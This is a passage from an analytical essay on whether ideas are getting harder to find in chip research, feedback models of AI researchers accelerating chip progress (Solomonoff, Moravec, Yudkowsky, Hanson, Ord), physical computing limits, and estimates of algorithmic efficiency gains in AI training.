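Dividing research spending by a wage counts each dollar as the same amount of effort, no matter who receives it. Bloom and colleagues defend this by arguing that less talented researchers earn less, so a decline in talent also lowers measured effort. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If ten brilliant researchers leave for software companies and a thousand ordinary ones replace them, each paid a fifth as much, measured effort rises 20-fold, though the new team may produce no more than the old one.

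To show how fragile the 18-fold figure is, Guzey and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

- Counting only each company's semiconductor research brings it down to 8, which is the paper's own narrow estimate.
- Assuming that half of the remaining research went into things like solar cells and sensors brings it to 4.
- Assuming that the typical researcher slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th, with a fourfold loss of ideas, brings it to 1.
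- Assuming that ageing companies make research twice as hard brings it to 0.5.

They present this as a hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that effort really stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues make the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

The first two steps are reasonable and would raise r to about 11. The third relies on a study of mathematically gifted young people and a guess about where they went to work. The last step doesn't correct the count of researchers. If a company needs twice as many people for the same progress because of bureaucracy, its research productivity has still halved.

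All four steps shrink the growth in effort, which makes the returns to chip research look even higher. But the data may also understate that growth, because company research budgets leave out university research and the cost of factories, and the price of factory equipment rose enormously over the same period. If these inputs grew faster than the ones in the data, the true r is lower than 5.

The budgets include laboratory equipment and materials as well as salaries. Bloom and colleagues convert the whole sum into a number of researchers, so their r describes the effect of increasing researchers and equipment together. If the two contributed equally and neither could fully replace the other, doubling the researchers but not the equipment would multiply effort by only 1.41. Each doubling of researchers would then yield about 2.6 doublings of transistors instead of 5.1.

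Better computers also helped make better chips. Guzey and colleagues note that a modern chip factory couldn't run without computers. They find it odd that Bloom and colleagues rejected gene sequencing as a case partly because Moore's law had contributed to it. The r of 5 therefore includes whatever help each generation of chips gave the engineers working on the next.

### Doublings as the measure of output

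Several critics object to measuring progress in doublings at all. In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) responded to an early abstract that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He did not find it surprising that the next doubling, to 64 million times, took 25 times as many researchers as the first.

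Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. It fell 18-fold if each idea instead raises the count by a fixed percentage.

Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose exponential growth because living standards have grown that way for more than a century. Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit doesn't matter if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can keep up a constant growth rate. That is the relevant question for any doubling trend, so this dispute doesn't affect r.

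The value of r depends on how technology is measured. Under Pollack's square-root rule, 22 doublings of transistors would give only 11 doublings of performance, and r would be about 2.6. Measurement also makes fields harder to compare than the table of β values suggests. Twice as much corn feeds twice as many people, but twice as many transistors rarely make a computer twice as useful, so a doubling in one field may not be equivalent to a doubling in another.

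Density growth also slowed over time, rather than holding steady at the assumed 35% a year. After 2008, the density of real products grew by a factor of only 1.6 per node, or about 23.5% a year with a new node every two years. If research effort kept growing at its average rate of 6.8% a year, r for those years was about 3.5. Bloom and colleagues note that any slowdown would strengthen their conclusion, since research productivity would have fallen even further. Forecasts that use r = 5 rely on a four-decade average that is probably too high for the most recent decade.

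### What happens when effort stops growing

*A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reproduces the chart that matters most for forecasters. It shows growth in transistor counts holding steady at 35% while the effective number of researchers rises steeply. As in the example of the invented laboratory, a chart of output alone would not show the increase in research effort.

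The research equation gives the path that chips would have followed if the number of researchers had stopped growing. With L fixed and λ at 1, the growth rate after t years is:

growth rate = 35% ÷ (1 + 0.068 × t)

| Years since effort stopped growing | Doubling time | Increase in transistors | Increase if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
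| 20 | 4.7 years | 83-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 30 | 6.0 years | 310-fold | 36,000-fold |

Five years into the slowdown, transistor counts would be only about a third of a doubling behind the old trend, a gap that is easy to mistake for one late product. After thirty years, they would be less than a hundredth of the level on that trend.

If research effort grew by 3.4% a year instead of 6.8%, the growth rate of transistor counts would gradually fall by half, and their doubling time would lengthen from two years to four.

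A field can therefore keep up steady exponential growth for as long as somebody pays for the increasing research effort. *Draft for comment*, an essay for readers outside academic economics, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues, against a common reading of Bloom and colleagues, that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Nintil calls it a very remote possibility that research will take up a large share of the economy. For chips, though, continuing the old trend for another 43 years would require another 18-fold increase in research effort, to more than 300 times the 1971 level.

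The 0.068 in the formula is the rate at which research effort had been growing before that growth stopped. The formula doesn't include r, so two fields whose research effort had been growing at the same rate would slow down equally quickly, even if their returns to research differed. For chips, the growth rate of density would halve in about 15 years. In a field where research effort had been doubling every year, the rate of progress would halve in about 17 months.

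## What if the chip designers ran on the chips? Feedback models from 1985 to 2026

People did all the research that Bloom and colleagues counted, and chip researchers thought no faster in 2014 than in 1971, despite much better chips. Since the 1980s, several writers have asked what would happen if the researchers were programs running on the chips they improved, so that each faster chip sped up work on the next. That scenario goes much further than today's design agents, which help human engineers with parts of a project.

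### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, put the idea into two equations. He assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, and that ten thousand machines with human-level ability would come close to matching them.

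In his model, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, scaled so that an R of 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price.

dc/dt = R · x

growth rate of x = 0.173 · c

Under the first equation, the same budget adds more scientists each year as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size. Solomonoff assumed that scientists don't duplicate work and that ideas don't get harder to find, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the research equation.

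Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite in a finite time, whatever the budget. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

He thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a community of ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and an annual budget of $10 million would then buy a tenth of a community.

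Solomonoff predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down before reaching it. He thought their weakest point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on replacing vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits. For replacements that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

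### Doublings that add up to four years

A simpler version, which Ord credits to Solomonoff, has no budget. The number of researchers is fixed, and each doubling of chip speed makes them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This version also sets β to 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into four years. The chip record gives a β of about 0.2 (with λ at 1), which means each doubling takes 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as much research as the one before. Researchers who work twice as fast after each doubling finish the next one in 1.15 ÷ 2, or 57%, of the time the last one took. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into 4.7 years.

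| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Sum of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research never gets harder | 1 | 0 | no limit | 50% | 4.0 years |
| Chip record | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 57% | 4.7 years |
| Chip record, with duplicated work | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | 66% | 5.9 years |
| Faster researchers, same laboratory equipment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 81% | 10.7 years |
| Research gets harder as fast as researchers speed up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | infinite |

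Diminishing returns as mild as those in the chip record add only about eight months. In Solomonoff's original model with R at 0.1, the same β delays the infinity from 11 years to about 15. The fourth row of the table matters more. The r of 5 comes from research budgets that paid for equipment as well as people, and if only the people speed up, the sum more than doubles but remains finite.

### Moravec's threshold and Kurzweil's alternative

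In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how weak the feedback could get before computer speed no longer became infinite at a finite date. He assumed that each addition to "world knowledge", W, multiplied computer speed, V, by a constant factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date, even if people also contribute at a steady pace.

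Moravec then called his own assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. V = W² still produced the infinity, but V = W produced only exponential growth.

Both cases imply a value for r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times speed doubles when cumulative research doubles. In Moravec's model, V is speed and W is the accumulated output of research, so V = W² means an r of 2 and V = W means an r of 1. The chip record, with an r of about 5, would be V = W⁵, well above the threshold.

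Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to one equation, in which computing power x grows at a rate equal to x raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is above 1, x becomes infinite in finite time, but this takes longer the closer the exponent is to 1. It takes 1 unit of time with an exponent of 2, 10 units with 1.1, and 100 with 1.01. In the research equation, with AI programs as the researchers, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, and the chip figures give an estimate of 1.8.

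Moravec also found a kind of growth between the two. If x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), it rises as an exponential of an exponential. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and x stays finite at every date. If the first doubling takes two years, the tenth is complete about 8 years from the start, the hundredth after about 16 and the thousandth after about 25.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this double-exponential form. Ord recounts that Kurzweil thought he could already see it in the long-run data on computing, and that he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This form could also arise if the number of AI researchers were proportional to x and each researcher's output were proportional to log x. Their total output would then be proportional to x log x.

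Kurzweil's objection to infinity is sound, but it gives little reason to prefer his own equation. A thousand doublings in 25 years is just as impossible, and all these equations must fail at some point. Long-run data can't settle the matter either, because growth can be double-exponential even when people do all the research, if knowledge builds on itself and spending on computing grows exponentially.

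### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, so Moore's law may already include this feedback. To test this, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 2008) how much the pace of Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or if somebody gave them sealed computers from 2018.

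Yudkowsky guessed that an 18-month doubling time would become 17 or 19 months, though he had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. One reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that modern chips are too complex to simulate on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost. Both could be partly right. Taking computers away from a chip company would stop its work, but doubling their speed wouldn't necessarily double its progress.

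The same test gives a very different result for engineers who run as software on the chips. If they receive chips that are six doublings ahead, they do everything 64 times as fast. A technical problem that would have delayed human engineers for ten years delays them for less than two months. Yudkowsky was explicit that this requires robots and sensors to speed up along with the thinking. If they don't, progress depends on how fast the engineers can build and measure things.

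In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounted a 2001 conversation with Kurzweil, whose charts showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace wouldn't increase. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them. Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence. The historical doubling time reflects how fast human engineers solved the problems, so faster engineers should solve them sooner.

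He also saw evidence in Intel's research investment, which had grown exponentially but more slowly than computing power. If it had grown as fast, Intel would have needed an implausible number of staff; his colleague Carl Shulman cited a figure of 343 million. This is an informal argument that r is above 1, and Bloom and colleagues' later figures support it.

The chip record is less informative about what happens when researchers think faster, because none ever did. The industry hired more people instead, and more people can't always replace more time. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research in 2013 and could, with difficulty, have doubled that. Because it chose not to, Yudkowsky inferred that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. A researcher who thinks twice as fast also reaches the earlier discovery sooner, so λ is probably closer to 1 for faster researchers than for additional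 ones. But neither faster nor additional researchers can speed up a laboratory test or a factory.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had been criticizing these models since the 1990s. He noted in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century while consumption per person doubled only about every 35 years, so rapid growth in one input had clearly not made the rest of the economy grow as fast.

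In an email, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. He argued that anyone can write equations that reach infinity and others that don't, and that the ones to trust are those that have explained past growth. In the usual models, output depends on many factors, each with diminishing returns, and growth speeds up only if enough factors increase together.

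If the exponents on research labour, equipment and factories are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, they add up to 1.2, so doubling all three inputs more than doubles the output, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.41. A model in which chips speed up only the researchers therefore needs an explanation of where the equipment and factories come from. Hanson made a similar complaint to Yudkowsky in 2008. He called the model "extremely stark" and pointed out that companies such as Intel trade off the speed of their workers against salary and experience.

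Hanson inferred from earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry, that the next one might give an economy that doubles every week to every month. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about method. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured quantities and distrusted new abstractions. Yudkowsky cited the economist Robert Lucas's point that a statistical pattern can break when the conditions behind it change. This point applies to a doubling time measured on human engineers.

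Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the doubling time, since it would be odd for research to take the same amount of time regardless of who was doing it. Hanson's point about the missing factors has also held up well. It is why the table above has a fourth row, and factories are a bigger problem for the four-year sum than the difficulty of research.

### Generation time

The four-year sum assumes both that the researchers think faster and that they can move onto better chips after two years, then after one more year, and eventually after a few minutes. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of such a feedback loop the generation time, and argues that most models neglect it.

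Continuous equations leave out the wait for faster chips. In the continuous version of the four-year model, researchers benefit from each improvement as soon as they make it, and chip speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years. The sum gives 1.1 years more because researchers wait for each doubling to finish before they get faster chips.

With a fixed wait, the infinity disappears. Suppose that a technology starts at level 1 and that each trip around the loop adds the square of its current level. The levels are:

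1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. In the stepped version, if each loop takes two years, the technology is at about 3.3 million after ten years. It grows very fast but is still finite at any given date, because every number in the list is finite and only finitely many loops fit before that date. This is true of any growth rule, however steep, and it remains true if the loops get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

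Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement for a vertical asymptote, meaning a date by which the technology passes every finite level. Two conditions must both hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit before some date.
- The improvements must add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the loops take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, their total passes ten years after about 12,000 loops and keeps rising without limit. There is then no asymptote, even if every loop multiplies the technology by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly faster, the total is about 101 years, and there is an asymptote even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to the technology.

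A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that the first condition holds. Doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. If every generation takes a year and the technology improves by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, its doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. On a chart, this looks like the start of the four-year sum, even though each generation still takes a year.

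Ord concludes that we should by default expect this kind of feedback to produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. He warns that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data which kind of growth is under way, because both conditions concern the whole future of the process. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### How long a chip generation takes

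For chips, the feedback loop includes designing the chip, manufacturing it and sometimes building a factory. OpenAI's Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL to tape-out and another seven months to reach working samples.

A new factory takes longer still. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites VerWey's study of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Companies can pay to expand faster, but *GATE* assumes that the added cost rises with about the fourth power of the pace of expansion for computing, compared with the square for ordinary capital. Doubling the pace would therefore multiply the added cost by about 16 for computing and by four for ordinary capital.

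The table shows how such delays change the four-year sum. Each generation doubles the researchers' speed, and the first takes two years in every row. In the second row, research and design take 17 of those 24 months, manufacture and testing take the other 7, and only research and design get faster. In the third, research takes 5 months and factory construction takes 19, VerWey's shortest regional figure.

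| Part of the loop that never gets faster | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 7 months of manufacture and testing | 2.0 years | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 19 months of factory construction | 2.0 years | 3.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| The whole loop (ordinary Moore's law) | 2.0 years | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

At year four, when the original sum reaches infinity, the chips in the second row have doubled twice. Their doubling time then settles at seven months, more than three times as fast as Moore's law. Progress can therefore be dramatic even with a floor on generation time, but the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If every generation needs a new factory, infinitely fast researchers save little more than three years out of twenty. Adding the chip record's β of 0.2 to the second row delays the tenth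 doubling by only another six months.

The numbers in the table are rough. Seven months is one company's experience, not a physical minimum. Chip companies also build one factory while they develop the process for the next, which can raise the growth rate. But Ord shows that a fixed delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it rules out an asymptote in continuous models too.

The assumption of one doubling per generation is more doubtful. Researchers running 64 times as fast would do 37 years of thinking during a seven-month wait, and could try to skip ahead. At the original 17 months of research per doubling, that is enough for 26 doublings in a single generation. But a chip that far ahead would depend on manufacturing steps nobody had tested, and testing them takes time in a factory. How far researchers could get by simulation alone is probably the most important unknown in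 the model, and we can't learn it from the historical record.

Past improvements in tools have mostly shortened the thinking part of the loop. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) traces these improvements from the formal checking methods of the 1980s, through languages that generate families of related circuits, to AI agents that write and repair designs. It gives no figure for the overall speed-up because projects from different decades aren't comparable. It also says that research has yet to show, among other things, that agents can successfully deliver silicon.

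*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which argues for automating the discovery of new chip designs, concedes that a better design still needs factory capacity, memory, packaging and acceptable yields (the share of chips that work). The leading factories serve their largest customers first. The paper proposes using older processes, at 12 or 7 nanometres, where capacity is plentiful and manufacturing is more predictable. That would shorten the feedback loop but give up the density gains of newer nodes.

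Yudkowsky had dropped Moore's law from his own forecasts by 2013, partly for this reason. He compared waiting for a new generation of chips to an investment with a low interest rate. An AI system would do better to spread onto existing chips or improve its own algorithms, and would turn to conventional factories only if those options ran out. Ord's range of loop times supports this. Developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the software around it takes seconds. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, so feedback through software alone needs its own analysis.

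### Physical limits on computing

Chips also fail Ord's second condition, because their improvements can't add up to infinity. The best-known limit is that irreversibly erasing one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Yudkowsky calculates that 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, would allow at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

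Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, using 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 250 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, a gap of 28 doublings in energy efficiency. But multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits, and if it erases a thousand, 18 doublings are left.

At one doubling every two years, 18 doublings would take 36 years. In the four-year sum, designing and manufacturing the eighteenth generation of chips takes eight minutes. Manufacturing time therefore makes the model unrealistic long before it reaches the energy limit.

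The limit is also proportional to temperature, so colder computers could do more with the same energy, although cooling them takes energy too. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit. Other limits are harder to get around. No part of a transistor can be thinner than an atom, and no signal can travel faster than light. Light could not cross a chip the size of the H100, about 28 millimetres across, within one cycle of a clock running faster than about 10 gigahertz.

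Ord adds that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. In that case progress would stall until someone developed a different kind of hardware, whose first generation would need new factories.

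## Falling compute needs of AI models: a software counterpart to Moore's law?

AI models can improve without new chips. Training a model means running examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does a task well. Developers measure this work in arithmetic operations, or "compute". Training efficiency rises when better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a later model passes a test after a tenth of the operations an earlier one needed, training efficiency has risen tenfold.

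The best-known early measurement starts from AlexNet, a network that in 2012 labelled photographs much better than earlier programs and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed the target at the accuracy of AlexNet, which put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They worked out when newer networks reached that target on the same 1.28 million training photographs, and counted the operations:

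operations = passes through the photographs × number of photographs × operations per photograph

| Network | Passes needed | Operations per photograph | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 billion | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |

EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to train to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Efficiency therefore doubled 5.5 times in about seven years, or once every 16 months. Most of the saving came from needing fewer passes over the training data.

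The 44-fold efficiency gain depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet was within half a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. Stopping there would cut the gain to 30-fold but lengthen the doubling time only to about 18 months.

Hernandez and Brown compared their result with an 11-fold gain over the same period at what they called the original Moore's law rate. But an 11-fold gain in seven years means doubling every two years, the rate Moore adopted in 1975. At the yearly doubling in his 1965 article, the gain would have been 128-fold, well above the gain from software.

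They were also struck that Moore had seen only six doublings when he drew his line, about as many as they had, and that extending it predicted the smartphone. An iPhone 11 has 8.5 billion transistors. Starting from 64 in 1965 and doubling every two years gives 8.6 billion in 2019, but Moore's 1965 line doubled every year, which would have given about a billion billion. Extrapolating from six doublings correctly predicted that transistor counts would keep rising but greatly overestimated how fast, so a software trend of the same length deserves the same caution.

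Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure probably understated total progress in image recognition, because it measures gains only after AlexNet and so leaves out the breakthrough that made AlexNet possible. They found faster gains in translation, where a 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61 times less computation.

Efficiency gains multiply the effect of using more computation. The largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as many operations in 2018 as in 2012, and each operation was about 25 times as effective. Together, these changes increased "effective compute" by a factor of 7.5 million, meaning that developers would have needed that much more computation to match the 2018 results with 2012 methods.

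### Estimates for language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be very expensive, so most estimates rely on published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 of these results and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months.

A simpler method is to pick a test score and measure how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls. A 2026 review by Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Judging by how scores rise with computation among OpenAI's models, training became two to five times as efficient each year.

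With few data points, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival model, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

Tests also wear out. A model from 2020 gets almost nothing right on a hard test from 2025, and a model from 2025 gets almost everything right on a test from 2020, so no single test covers both. Ho and another group of colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Their method gives every model one number for its capability and every test one number for its difficulty and another for its steepness:

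expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores. Two models with no tests in common can be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their tests, just as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

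A gain in capability can be converted into an equivalent increase in computation. If ten times the computation adds 10 points of capability, and models trained a year apart with equal computation differ by 7.8 points, then the newer software has the same effect as multiplying computation by 10^0.78, or about six. The main estimate was sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other analyses of the data gave 20-fold and tenfold.

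The table lists this estimate alongside others, including two from 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. The ranges come from Epoch AI's review.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | 1.4-fold | – | 24 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | – | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
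| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI reviewer's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |
| Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |

The reviewer, who worked on some of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks gains of several-fold a year are likely. That seems fair, since nearly every method supports that conclusion. But the methods share weaknesses. One of the reviewer's papers relies on the assumption that all companies had equally good software at any given moment. Whitfill argued that this assumption is wrong and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, so efficiency rises faster on those tests than on real work.

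### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped its modern parts for older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, implied a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. When the changes were combined, the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.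 Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, such as better data, the total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, they extended both curves to the training computation of a notable 2023 model, about 10²² operations.

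| Change, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The total is 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The first two changes account for 88% of this, measured in doublings, and both have a greater effect in larger training runs.

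By their figures, the efficiency advantage of current transformers over LSTMs roughly doubles with every eightfold increase in training computation. If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows about 63% a year, so efficiency measured against an LSTM would keep doubling every 17 months even if nobody invented anything new.

This growth can disappear when the baseline changes. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows exponentially, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that measure there is no progress.

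In chip design, a process node that doubles transistors per square millimetre does so for watch chips and server chips alike, and the gain remains even if chips never get bigger. But a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have seen only a 20-fold software gain in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. If energy or chip supply stopped training runs from growing, part of the measured software trend would stop too. A chart of efficiency doesn't show this dependence on growing computation, just as a chart of transistor counts doesn't show the growth in the number of researchers.

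The size of the effect is uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped short of 10¹⁷ operations, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only a sevenfold gain to the transformer, or about 20% of nine years' progress, and finds no clear slowdown after its arrival. But its statistical method would tend to miss gains that depend on scale, so the experiments are better evidence on this point, despite their small size.

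A company could settle much of this with its own data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how, using invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the software gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

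Davidson suspects that companies compare methods every few months, when their training runs have grown only a little, so their internal figures should be only slightly too high. The error is much larger in comparisons that span a decade.

### How much came from better data

Much of the gain attributed to "algorithmic progress" may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency (3.6 doublings), and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.9 doublings).

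The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates. The test was small-scale, so it would have missed most of any gain that appears only in large training runs.

In 2019 the collection consisted of web pages that enough Reddit users had voted for. By 2025, developers had far larger collections and used trained programs to select the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suspect that such filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text, and note that there is a limit to how far developers can filter a fixed supply of text. Developers may be able to get around that limit by having models write new training material, but the experiment did not cover this approach.

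Training a model on data written by a larger one can make efficiency gains look bigger than they are. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the computation needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself provide a way to build a more capable model with the same computation.

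### What AI companies reported in late 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the strongest claim that software now matters more than the size of training runs. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's very largest models having used more.

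This evidence limits how much Gundlach and colleagues' explanation can account for. An old invention yields larger gains only as training runs get larger. If models improved a great deal in 2026 without much growth in compute, something else must have improved, and Epoch AI's reviewer considers better data the more likely cause. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. A software gain can therefore require a lot of compute even if the final training run does not.

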